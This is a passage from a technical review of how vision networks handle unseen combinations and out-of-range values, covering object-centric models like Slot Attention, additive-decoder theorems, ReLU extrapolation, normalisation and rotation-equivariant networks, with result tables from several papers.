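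When a single object has a new combination of properties, however, one slot must represent all of them. For a square on the right, the slot's vector must encode both "square" and "right", and the decoder must draw a square in that position. Competition between slots does not ensure this, so any success must come from other parts of the model.

### Pills, hearts and pentominoes

Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, tested Slot Attention on new combinations of properties. They left pills in half of the hues out of training on 3D Shapes, and hearts at half of the rotations out of training on dSprites. For comparison, they trained a Wasserstein autoencoder, which has no slots. In the table, the number before each arrow is the reconstruction error on familiar images, and the number after it is the error on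 the left-out combinations. The last row comes from a follow-up with a one-slot model.

| Dataset | Hidden combinations | Model with slots | Without slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | pills in half of the hues | 1.63 → 9.76 | 18.66 → 180.34 |
| dSprites | hearts at half of the rotations | 1.50 → 3.06 | 7.10 → 14.20 |
| Pentominoes | four of 12 shapes at half of the rotations | 1.11 → 2.15 | 5.30 → 10.55 |

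The model clearly succeeded on the pills, since errors below 20 on 3D Shapes are usually invisible. The paper attributes this to the position information in the features and to the decoder drawing one object at a time. The masks may also help, because the decoder outputs an object's outline and colours separately, so it may be able to combine a familiar outline with a colour it has used only on other shapes.

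Slot Attention did less well on the hearts, which were recognisable and at the right angle but wrong in their details. The average error doesn't reflect this because details such as a heart's dip cover very few pixels. At 3.06, it is well below 10, the level under which dSprites reconstructions usually look perfect. The error also roughly doubled both with and without slots, so by this measure slots made reconstructions more accurate overall but didn't reduce the proportional increase in error on the missing combinations.

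Montero and colleagues suspected that the test had removed local features from the training data as well as combinations. Among the dSprites shapes, only the heart has a dip, so leaving out half of its rotations also leaves out every small patch of pixels that shows the dip at those angles. A decoder that builds shapes out of local features would have to produce these patches without having been trained on them, a problem that does not arise for pills in new hues.

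To test this explanation, the team made a dataset from the 12 pentominoes, the shapes that five equal squares can form when joined edge to edge. Their outlines all consist of straight lines and right angles. The dataset's 960,000 images vary in shape, size, rotation and position. The team left four shapes at rotations above 180 degrees out of the training images, but the images of the other eight still included lines and corners at those angles.

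The model redrew the combinations withheld from training convincingly, while the autoencoder without slots failed, especially at angles far from those in training. The model could even draw pentominoes that were left out of training entirely. Its error on these shapes was 2.47 when one was left out, 2.63 when three were, and 6.37 when six were. With six left out, some shapes came out deformed.

This supports the local-features explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents shape and rotation as separate factors. The accuracy of reading the shape from the internal code fell from 97.7 per cent on familiar combinations to 49.9 per cent on hidden ones. The error in reading the rotation rose from 0.022 to 0.42, almost as high as the 0.48 of the autoencoder without slots. The model could apparently reconstruct the image correctly from edges and corners without a code that reliably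 identified the shape or its angle.

The pentomino model had only one slot, because several slots tended to split a single pentomino between them. So its success can't come from competition between slots, though separating the figure from the background may have helped. The team trained only one model per test and reported no dSprites result for new pairings of shape and position, so it is unclear whether Slot Attention can draw the squares on the right that earlier autoencoders failed to draw.

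### One unfamiliar object in a familiar scene

If a model gives each object a separate slot, an error on one object should at least not spread to the others. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) tested this on five datasets with four object-based models, including Slot Attention, and two kinds of variational autoencoder. They trained 250 models on the original images, then altered one object per test image. Depending on the dataset, they shifted its colour, gave it a texture in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or added a triangle to scenes that had never contained one.

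The object-based models usually still separated the objects, though some did so moderately less well when the texture changed. Predictions of the unaltered objects' properties stayed about as accurate as before, but predictions for the altered object were often much worse, even for properties that had not changed.

Retraining on altered scenes did not significantly improve the small network that reads properties from the slots, so the encoder had probably lost or scrambled the information. Schott and colleagues had similarly traced failures on single objects to the encoder. Slots therefore limit errors to one object but don't prevent them.

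These tests mostly involve unfamiliar values, so they provide little evidence about new combinations of familiar ones. They also don't establish that slots contain damage better than ordinary codes, because the variational autoencoders were often already too poor at predicting properties for a clear comparison.

### Seven slots or 256 patches

Large pretrained encoders, which represent each patch of an image with one vector, are an alternative to slots. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, using scenes with three to six objects from three rendered worlds, CLEVRTex (CLEVR with detailed materials), Super-CLEVR (vehicles) and MOVi-C (scanned everyday objects). In CLEVRTex, shape, size and material allow 192 kinds of object.

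The team reserved a fifth of the property combinations for testing and trained on progressively smaller shares of the rest, always with 40,000 images. Every object in the test scenes had a reserved combination. A transformer with either two or five layers received the image code and a question, such as how many objects have a certain material, and chose the answer.

DINOv2 represents an image as 256 patch vectors. The slot model, DINOSAURv2, uses Slot Attention to compress these into seven slots and is trained to reconstruct the DINOv2 vectors instead of the pixels. A control for representation size also compresses the 256 vectors into seven, but with an ordinary attention layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about scenes with unseen kinds of object.

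| Dataset | Share of combinations in training | 256 patches, 2 layers | 7 slots, 2 layers | 256 patches, 5 layers | 7 compressed vectors, 5 layers | 7 slots, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 78.9 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex | 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 67.9 | 73.3 |
| CLEVRTex | 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR | 10% | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 65.2 | 64.6 |
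| Super-CLEVR | 5% | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| Super-CLEVR | 1% | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| MOVi-C | 80% | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C | 40% | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| MOVi-C | 20% | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 54.0 |

With two layers, slots did better than patches in eight of the nine settings, by up to 12.3 points. With five layers, patches did better in five settings and slots in three. The paper concludes that slots are superior in the harder settings, but with five layers their lead at the lowest coverage was at most 0.4 points. Slots did better than seven compressed vectors in seven of the nine settings with five layers and in all nine with two, so their advantage doesn't come only from being a shorter code.

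However, the shorter code takes less computing to process. On Super-CLEVR at 10 per cent coverage, the patches needed about 1.5 times as much computing to match the slots, and three times as much to score 3.5 points higher. These figures cover only the question-answering network and exclude the slot model's extra training on images from each training set, which may also have given it an advantage over the generic DINOv2 features.

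Slots had a larger advantage over patches when there were fewer images. On MOVi-C at the highest coverage, patches outperformed slots only with all 40,000 images and five layers. Coverage again mattered more than the number of images. Nearly every model did at least as well with 16,384 images at the highest coverage as with 40,000 at the middle level.

Kapl and colleagues also gave the transformer the true properties of every object. On CLEVRTex, it answered almost every question about unseen objects correctly after training on 80 per cent of the combinations, but struggled to reach 80 per cent accuracy after training on 20 per cent. So when training covers few combinations, the transformer can fail to generalize even with a perfect description of every object.

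### When an image is a sum of objects

Several theorems specify when an object-based model must handle new sets of objects. The simplest case is a picture that is literally a sum. Take two balls on a black background, one on the left and one on the right, each either low or high. If training never shows both balls high, pixel arithmetic still gives the missing picture:

both high = only left high + only right high − both low.

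Two balls that don't overlap affect different pixels, so the sum is correct here. The same arithmetic failed for the single bright spot in the previous section because its row and column jointly determine which pixels light up.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, prove a general version for autoencoders trained without labels. They assume that the true images are sums of one picture per object and that the decoder has the same form,

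*f*(*z*) = *f*₁(*z*₁) + … + *f*ₖ(*z*ₖ),

where *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are separate blocks of the code. The model must reconstruct its training images perfectly, the combinations in training must form one connected region, and each object's picture must change in a sufficiently nonlinear way. Each block then describes exactly one object, and the decoder correctly draws every recombination of the object states seen in training. The objects may be strongly correlated in training.

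The experiment trained the decoders on images of two balls that were never both in the upper half. The additive decoder generated images with both balls there, but an ordinary decoder could not. On a 100-point measure of how well the codes matched the balls' true heights in that unseen region, the additive model scored 89.5 and the ordinary one 73.7.

Occlusion breaks the main assumption because, when one ball partly hides the other, the overlapping pixels show the front ball's colour, not the sum of both. Lachapelle and colleagues removed such images from the tests in which the balls could overlap. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover Slot Attention either, because the softmax makes each object's mask depend on all the other slots.

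Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow other ways of combining objects, provided that the rule is known. They write an image as

*f*(*z*) = *C*(φ₁(*z*₁), …, φₖ(*z*ₖ)),

where each φ draws one object and *C* combines the drawings, for example by placing one in front of another. The model receives the true factor values and has the correct *C* built in. If it matches the training images perfectly, it also draws every new set correctly, subject to some technical conditions and two requirements on the data. Every state of each object must occur in training, and the training images that show an object in a given state must together reveal all of its pixels.

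The proof isolates one object at a time. When *C* is a plain sum, a small change to one object changes the image by exactly the change in that object's drawing, so the training images determine how each drawing varies. Occlusion hides part of this information, but training images in which the front object is out of the way can supply it.

In the main experiment, one of two shapes always stayed close to a standard state while the other varied. The table gives R² scores over all combinations, including the unseen ones.

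| Model and training data | R² |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one shape varying at a time | −0.500 |
| Built-in *C*, one shape varying at a time | 0.951 |
| Built-in *C*, some object states missing | 0.895 |
| Built-in *C*, shapes always similar and heavily overlapping | 0.589 |

The ordinary network scored 0.948 on familiar combinations, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain its failure. Another version with a built-in *C* scored 0.979 even though it violated one of the theorem's conditions. The conditions are therefore sufficient for composition but not always necessary.

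In both theorems, an object's state includes its shape, colour, size and position. The theorems guarantee generalization to new sets of objects, but not to new combinations of properties within an object. If all the pills in training are red, whether the model can handle a blue pill depends on the networks that encode and draw each object.

### Why the encoder needs its own guarantee

An autoencoder can fail on a new combination of objects even if its decoder could draw that combination from the right slots. Training forces the encoder to invert the decoder only on training images, so the encoder can return the wrong slots for the new combination. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with an additional training loss.

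The new theorem builds on an earlier one in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), which gives conditions under which a model recovers the objects in a scene without labels. Each pixel may depend on only one object at a time, and an object's pixels must share information, so that the object can't be split into independent parts. The new theorem also requires an additive decoder and training data that contains every state of each object, with no gaps between the combinations it covers.

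The extra loss works as follows. The encoder finds the slots of two training images. The method mixes these slots at random to form a new set *z*′, the decoder *f* draws it, and the encoder *g* analyses the drawing. Training then reduces the average of

‖*g*(*f*(*z*′)) − *z*′‖²,

which is zero only when the encoder recovers the slots that went into the drawing. Since the additive decoder draws new sets correctly, it can supply the encoder with the combinations missing from the training data. The theorem guarantees composition for the whole autoencoder when both this loss and the ordinary reconstruction error are zero.

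The team tested the idea on scenes with two shapes that never overlapped. All versions of Slot Attention had an R² score of 0.99 on familiar combinations. The table shows their R² scores on new combinations, and each row adds a change to the version in the row above.

| Version of Slot Attention | Object properties read from slots | Reconstructed image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
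| Extra loss for the encoder | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Fixed starting slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Even with only two shapes, the standard model did clearly worse on new sets, which it is supposed to handle well. Making the decoder additive barely changed the scores because the encoder still failed. Fixing the starting slots helped, probably because random starting slots can give the same image different codes. However, the random start also lets Slot Attention add slots for larger scenes, so fixing it may make the model less flexible.

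*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* argues that designing an encoder that generalizes to unseen combinations by construction is generally infeasible, because the constraints it would need are far more complex than those for a decoder. As a rough intuition, a decoder can draw each object independently of the others, whereas an encoder must first determine which pixels belong to which object. The paper favours learning a decoder and then inverting it to find the code that would produce a given image.

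### Shadows, reflections and traffic lights

Objects in real scenes often change each other's appearance. If a shiny cube reflects a cylinder or lies in its shadow, the cube's pixels depend on both objects. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions exclude such interactions. Their random mixing could also produce implausible scenes, such as one with two backgrounds.

In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) relax the assumption, requiring only that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. For example, moving the front half of a car without the back half destroys the car, while one object's reflection in another leaves both intact.

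They measure complexity with derivatives of the image *f*. At order 0, two objects never affect the same pixel at the same time. At order 1 they may, but their effects add up, so the mixed second derivative ∂²*f*/∂*z*ᵢ∂*z*ⱼ is zero for any variables *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ of different objects. At order 2, one object can change how strongly a pixel responds to the other, but the mixed third derivatives must be zero. They prove that models can separate and recombine objects at all three orders, and show that the 2023 results for separate pixels and for additive decoders are the order 0 and order 1 cases.

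Brady and colleagues also built a transformer that penalises interactions between slots when drawing the image. It separated objects about as well as models with more specialised designs. The experiments measured only object separation, so they are not evidence that the model handles new sets of objects.

Models must make some assumption about how objects interact. *Relational Structural Causal Models* proves that data from some sets of objects can't determine what happens in an unseen set, and illustrates this with traffic scenes. Suppose a pedestrian signal can show "walk" or "drive", and no car in training has more than one signal. One model assumes that a car usually brakes if any of its signals shows "walk". Another assumes that it usually brakes if an odd number of them do. The two models agree on every training scene. If a car then meets two signals that both show "walk" and nobody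 is crossing, the first model gives an 80 per cent chance of braking and the second gives 20 per cent. Even with perfect slots for the car and both signals, the training data can't determine which model is right.

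## Values beyond the training range

In a composition test, every value appears somewhere in the training images, so a network with an additive code has a vector for each value and can add them to represent a new combination. An extrapolation test uses values absent from training, so the network has had no sums from which to learn their vectors.

The problem already arises with a single factor. Take two functions,

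*a*(*x*) = *x* and *b*(*x*) = 0.5 − |*x* − 0.5|.

Two functions, *a* and *b*, can be equal everywhere on [0, 0.5] but differ at *x* = 1, where *a* gives 1 and *b* gives 0. Suppose *x* is a setting in a renderer and the function gives a square's horizontal position. As the setting rises, the square keeps moving right under *a* but reverses direction in the middle under *b*. Images made with settings up to 0.5 are identical in both cases, however many there are.

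Rejecting *b* because it has a kink requires a preference for smooth functions, which doesn't come from the data. Smooth functions that nearly agree on the training range can also diverge outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine with a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π they differ by at most 0.007, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. The choice between such continuations has to depend on something other than the data, which may be the network's design, the way training works, or an assumption that people build in, such as a symmetry.

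### Straight lines far from the data

Many of the networks in these experiments consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces that meet where units switch on or off. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that the network forms no new pieces outside the training range because it has no data there, so the outermost piece continues indefinitely. The paper fits such networks to *x*² between −3 and 3. If the last piece is tangent to the curve at *x* = 3, where the slope is 6, the network predicts 51 at *x* = 10 instead of 100.

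A function with finitely many pieces must eventually become straight, but that could happen very far away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, a different team from the one that studied random splits, prove how quickly it happens in infinitely wide two-layer networks. Starting at the origin, they move a distance *t* in a direction *v* and measure the slope over a further distance *h*:

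[*f*((*t* + *h*)*v*) − *f*(*tv*)] / *h*.

As *t* grows, this slope approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. In experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99, so the networks became nearly linear almost immediately.

These networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions, but only when the training data extended in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant or some inputs were always positive. Xu and colleagues relate this to missing combinations, such as when camels appear only in deserts. The training data then lack some directions, and a network may extrapolate even a simple rule incorrectly.

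Building the right kind of function into a network can help it extrapolate. A two-layer network with quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic function well, though a four-layer one did not. *Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos with random-feature Hamiltonian neural networks* (2026) uses a network with the structure of Hamilton's equations, which derive a system's motion from its energy. The network was trained only on values of a control parameter up to 1.2, but it reproduced the onset and growth of chaotic motion at higher values. Its average error there in the size of the region that the motion covers was 0.62 cells, compared with 0.091 for untrained values inside the training range.

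### Drift towards a constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions often approached the best constant guess as inputs became less familiar. This guess is the single answer that would give the lowest average training error if the network ignored its input. It is the average label when training with squared error, and the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier.

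The team tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets with three kinds of training loss. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training another model to distinguish it from the training set. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the tested networks' predictions generally were to the constant guess. Networks that also estimated their own uncertainty gave higher estimates on unfamiliar images, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

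Kang and colleagues propose a two-part explanation. First, training makes each layer respond mainly to the few directions that familiar inputs use. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so they tend to shrink as they pass through the layers. Second, the output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that layers add regardless of the input. When the team calculated what a trained network would output if its features at a late layer were zero, the result was close to the best constant guess.

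Predictions don't always drift toward the constant guess on unfamiliar inputs. They moved away from it on digits altered to fool the network, and also when a network estimated people's ages from photographs with speckled noise, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. In both cases the internal features grew instead of shrinking, which supports the proposed mechanism.

The drift can be useful when the constant guess is cautious. In one task with ten classes, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. The average reward for naming any particular class was −3.5, so a network that predicted rewards abstained more often as images became noisier. An ordinary classifier never abstained.

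This account fits the pull towards the training average that Schott and colleagues measured, but not their finding that predictions of the other, familiar factors stayed accurate. If all of an image's features shrank, every prediction should drift towards the average. To explain both findings, the shrinkage would have to affect mainly the features that carry the unfamiliar factor, and neither study tested whether it does. Also, most of the shifts Kang and colleagues studied were changes such as blur, noise or drawing style, rather than larger values of a factor the network had to predict.

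### How both accounts can hold for images

A sloping line eventually moves away from any constant, so the two accounts seem to conflict. A toy network with two pixels shows how both can be true:

prediction = 5 + 2 × max(0, *p*₁) + 0 × max(0, *p*₂).

If only the first pixel is lit, brightness values of 1, 3 and 10 give predictions of 7, 11 and 25, which lie on a straight line. The prediction is 5 at any brightness if only the second pixel is lit. The theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns inputs that move ever further in one direction, which for an image means multiplying the brightness of every pixel. Real pixels have a maximum brightness, and the theory of Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of limited size. A larger or shifted object mostly lights different pixels, so the image changes direction without moving far from the origin.

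The network's design also matters. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that an infinitely wide network with at least one layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within a layer, gives bounded outputs however far the input is from the training data, though these outputs can still be wrong. In their experiments, the outputs of standard networks often grew without control outside the training range, and adding one layer normalisation largely prevented this.

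The toy network gives the second pixel a weight of zero, but a real network may not. If a pixel is black in every training image, the gradient for its first-layer weights in a fully connected network is always zero. Those weights keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them, and they affect the prediction when an object appears at that pixel. Convolutions reduce this problem by applying the same filters at every position, though later layers may still treat each position separately.

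*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) argues more generally that extrapolation fails when a test input depends on gradient directions that were not used in training. Its network, trained on handwritten digits, recognised most printed digits fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9.

If no training image shows a shape on the far right, the pixels there should always be black, so training teaches a decoder to leave them black. This may be why the autoencoders of Montero and colleagues did not draw shapes further right than those in their training data.

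### Normalising within a context

One way to improve extrapolation is to remove the unfamiliar part of the input before the network processes it. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues tested this with visual analogies in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (2020). The network received three green squares, A, B and C, and had to choose a fourth, D, from seven options so that C differed from D as A differed from B. The squares varied in size, brightness, horizontal position and vertical position, each with 42 levels. Training used only the lowest seven levels of each, and the five test regions used successively higher groups of seven.

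An encoder turns each square into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, the method takes the numbers from the four squares of a candidate analogy, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the number at one position equals the size level. Levels 2, 4, 3 and 5 become −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34. Levels 37, 39, 38 and 40 become the same four values, as do levels 12, 24, 18 and 30, which are six times the first set. The later layers therefore receive numbers like those in training even when the sizes are outside the training range.

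The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give about 14 per cent.

| Normalisation | Training region | Nearest test region | Farthest test region |
|---|---|---|---|
| within each analogy | 99.1 | 77.0 | 61.6 |
| within groups that mix two analogies | 55.3 | 41.5 | 31.6 |
| across a batch of analogies | 99.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| none | 94.8 | 23.9 | 16.7 |

The improvement depends on normalising over the right group of images, which the designers chose because they knew how the task was built. The encoder's performance is still notable because its training images included no large or bright squares. But its code for unfamiliar squares must have been imperfect, since accuracy falls with distance from the training range.

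Normalisation also discards absolute size, so by itself it can't help a network estimate a square's size. In another task, where the network had to predict the next image of a changing square, Webb and colleagues kept the average and standard deviation and restored them before the network generated the predicted image. On squares that were on average nearly three times as large as those in training, the error was 0.0056, compared with 0.0675 without normalisation.

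### New pairings of known values and differences

Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, turn extrapolation into composition. They describe an unfamiliar input *x* as a familiar input *x*′, called the anchor, plus a difference *x* − *x*′ that also occurs between training inputs. Only the pairing is new. The prediction is a dot product of two learned vectors, one for the difference and one for the anchor:

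*h*(*x*) = *f*(*x* − *x*′) · *g*(*x*′).

Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3, with outputs 2, 4 and 8. Each cell of the next table gives the output for the sum of the anchor and the difference. A question mark means the sum is above the training range, and a dash means it is below.

| Difference | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | – | – | 2 |
| −1 | – | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
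| 1 | 4 | 8 | ? |
| 2 | 8 | ? | ? |

The input 5 is anchor 3 plus difference 2. Both appear in training, but not together. If each learned vector has only one number, every row must be a multiple of every other row. In the row for difference 0, the output for anchor 3 is four times the output for anchor 1. The same ratio must hold in the row for difference 2, where the output for anchor 1 is 8, so the predicted output for 5 is 4 × 8 = 32. This is correct if the true function is 2 to the power *x*.

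However, the same three training points also lie on the curve *x*² − *x* + 2, which gives 22 at *x* = 5 and needs vectors with three numbers. The method therefore selects one continuation by assuming a vector length, which the training points don't determine. Netanyahu and colleagues prove that the method works when the true function can be written with short vectors and the training pairs cover enough of the table. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) interprets the method as a special case of composition, with the dot product as the rule for combining the parts.

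In the example, the training inputs span a width of 2, so no training difference is larger than 2 and the furthest input the method can reach is 5. Netanyahu and colleagues found the same limit in their experiments, where predictions were accurate for about one width beyond the training range. The method did well on periodic functions but much worse on polynomials, which lack the repeated structure it relies on.

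In a simulated task, a robot had to push an object to places on the opposite side from those in training. The average distance from the goal was 0.02 with this method and 0.258 with an ordinary network. A version with anchors and differences but no dot product reached 0.159, so most of the improvement came from restricting the way the two combine to a dot product. On an easier reaching task, a plain linear model did as well as the full method.

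The method needs a representation of the input in which the difference between two inputs is meaningful. The experiments used simulator states or compressed descriptions of three-dimensional objects. Subtracting the pixels of one dSprites image from another doesn't give "four steps to the right", so an image model would first need an encoder that produces a usable code for the unfamiliar image. The encoders in earlier experiments failed at this step.

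### When the range is a circle

Some factors, such as hue, appear to have a highest value but don't. Hues form a circle, so every hue lies between two others. This affects how to interpret several extrapolation tests, including one in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020).

Researchers trained 1,080 variational autoencoders on simulated images of a robot finger and a cube. The scenes varied in seven factors, and the training images included eight of the cube's twelve hues. Small models were then trained to predict the factors from the autoencoders' codes. When the test hues were new to the small models but not to the encoder, more disentangled codes gave lower errors. When the hues were also new to the encoder, the link between disentanglement and error was much weaker, and on photographs of the real robot it was minor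 at best. This is further evidence that generalization often fails in the encoder.

The hues missing from the encoder's training data were 30, 60, 90 and 240 degrees. The first three lie between the trained hues of 0 and 120, and the last lies between 210 and 270, so this is interpolation. In a separate test labelled extrapolation, the small models were trained on hues of 210, 270, 300 and 330 degrees and tested on a hue of 0, which is only 30 degrees from 330. The score also excludes predictions of hue, so it measures whether an unfamiliar colour disrupts predictions of position and joint angles, not whether a model can continue a scale.

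Hue would be better described by two numbers, the sine and cosine of its angle. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* shows that these coordinates turn extrapolation of a periodic function into interpolation, because inputs outside the training range fall on the same circle as those inside it. Choosing them again requires knowledge from outside the data, and they would be wrong for size, which doesn't return to its starting point.

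Although hue is circular, an unseen hue can still require unfamiliar pixel values. Montero and colleagues removed floors with hues from cyan to magenta, which lie between green and red, from the training data. The remaining hues, from red through yellow to green, contain little blue light, so the decoder rarely had to produce a floor with a bright blue channel during training, which may explain why it failed to draw magenta floors.

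### Whether every test image is an extrapolation

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, object to the usual distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. They define interpolation as a test point lying in the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training points. For points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point is likely to be in the hull only if the number of training points exceeds roughly

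2^(*d*/2) / *d*.

In 100 dimensions, a training set needs about 11 trillion points before a new point is likely to fall inside its convex hull, and even a small dSprites image has 4,096 pixels. Using networks' internal codes instead of pixels doesn't avoid the problem. When Balestriero and colleagues took 30 numbers from the codes of various networks, or from random projections of the images, at most 22 per cent of test images were inside the hull, and often none were. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had noted the same consequence of defining extrapolation as falling outside the hull. Since networks classify ordinary test images well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will fail.

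They are right about the hull, but in experiments on factor grids, extrapolation means testing on factor values outside the training range. In dSprites, every pixel is black or white, so no image can be an average of different images. Every test image that differs from the training images is therefore outside the hull, even on a random split. Yet in Schott and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50 did far better on the random split than on extrapolation. The factor values predict this difference, but the hull in pixel space does not.

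How far a point is from the boundary of the training data may matter more than which side it is on. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that image classification requires going outside the convex hull of the training data, even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but describes the extent of this extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

The hull is more informative when applied to the factors themselves, but a composition test can then also involve extrapolation. In the MPI3D composition test, the pairs of arm-joint positions in training form an L shape, and the hull covers only part of the missing corner. Of the 1,156 hidden pairs, 595 lie outside the hull, although both positions in each pair appear separately in training. About half of the test therefore counts as extrapolation, which may be one reason networks did so badly on it.

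## Networks with built-in symmetry

One assumption that can help a network extrapolate is that moving an object changes the image in the same way wherever the object starts. Designers can build such a symmetry into a network or train the network to learn it.

### Shifting a five-pixel image

A row of five pixels with only the second one lit can be written as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The shift *T* moves every pixel one place to the right, with the last pixel returning to the start. Applying *T* once gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and applying it five times restores the original. The shifts by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 places form a *group*, because combining any two of them gives a shift in the same set, and the set contains a shift that undoes each one.

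*Equivariance* means that transforming the input of a function *f* transforms its output in a fixed, corresponding way:

*f*(*Tx*) = *T*′*f*(*x*) for every image *x*.

If *f* returns the number of the lit pixel, its output changes from 2 to 3, so *T*′ means "add 1, and go from 5 back to 1". If *f* only returns whether any pixel is lit, *T*′ changes nothing, and *f* is *invariant*. A convolution is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same filter everywhere. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it turns the original row into (0, 1, −1, 0, 0) and the shifted row into (0, 0, 1, −1, 0).

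Suppose *f* is equivariant and gives the correct answer *y*₀ for one image *x*₀. For the image *k* shifts away,

*f*(*Tᵏx*₀) = *T*′*ᵏf*(*x*₀) = *T*′*ᵏy*₀,

which is the correct answer for that image too. The network needs no training at the other positions. If a shape recogniser is invariant to shifts and correctly identifies dSprites squares on the left, it must also identify them on the right. An equivariant decoder that can draw squares on the left can draw them on the right for the same reason.

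An equivariant function can still be wrong. For example, a function that always outputs a position one place too far to the right is equivariant but never correct. The network must still be correct at one position for every combination of the other factors, such as each shape in each size.

### Which factors qualify

The guarantee holds only if the factor's values are linked by transformations that form a group, the network has the correct rule for how these transformations change an image, and the transformations do not destroy information. For example, shifting (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) to the right without wrap-around gives a blank row, from which no function can recover the position.

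| Factor | Transformation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Position | shift | objects can leave the frame |
| Rotation in the image plane | rotation | most angles require blending pixels |
| Hue | turn of the colour circle | none in the values, which form a circle |
| Size | enlargement | there is a largest and a smallest size |
| Shape | no natural one | each change of shape needs its own rule |
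| Turn in three dimensions | turn of the object | hidden surfaces come into view |

Changes in position and in-plane rotation come close to being group actions on images. Rotating an image by an angle other than a multiple of a quarter-turn requires interpolation between pixels, so image rotation is only approximately a group action, as *Learning Group Actions on Latent Representations* notes. Changes in position can move objects out of the frame. Wrap-around borders prevent this, but *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that such borders exist only in synthetic environments such as games.

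They also object to treating size as a group, because enlarging the largest object would then have to turn it into the smallest. They use a *monoid* instead, which keeps the rule for combining transformations but doesn't require that each can be undone. The proof above doesn't rely on undoing a transformation, so it still shows that a network that is equivariant to enlargement and correct for the smallest objects is correct for all the larger ones that fit in the frame.

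Shapes can be arranged in a cycle, such as square to ellipse to heart and back to square, which is formally a group. But no general rule turns the pixels of an ellipse into those of a heart, so the network has to learn each step from examples.

Rotations in three dimensions are harder still. When the robot arm in MPI3D rotates, previously hidden surfaces come into view, so the old image alone doesn't determine the new one.

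### Two rotation-equivariant networks

The benchmark of 17 methods included two networks with built-in equivariance to eight rotations, the multiples of 45 degrees. The smaller one has an eighth as many feature maps, so it needs about as much computing as the plain CNN. The larger one has about as many trainable parameters as the CNN but needs more computing. The table gives their R² scores multiplied by 100.

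| Dataset | Network | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | CNN | 82.3 | 33.1 | 83.1 | 57.7 |
| dSprites | smaller equivariant | 53.6 | −12.9 | 28.3 | −23.8 |
| dSprites | larger equivariant | 33.7 | −8.6 | 32.7 | −25.9 |
| CelebGlow | CNN | 95.4 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 57.9 |
| CelebGlow | smaller equivariant | 85.7 | 59.9 | 82.0 | 44.1 |
| CelebGlow | larger equivariant | 97.3 | 81.7 | 96.1 | 66.4 |
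| MPI3D | CNN | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| MPI3D | smaller equivariant | 95.3 | 23.6 | 12.3 | −44.3 |
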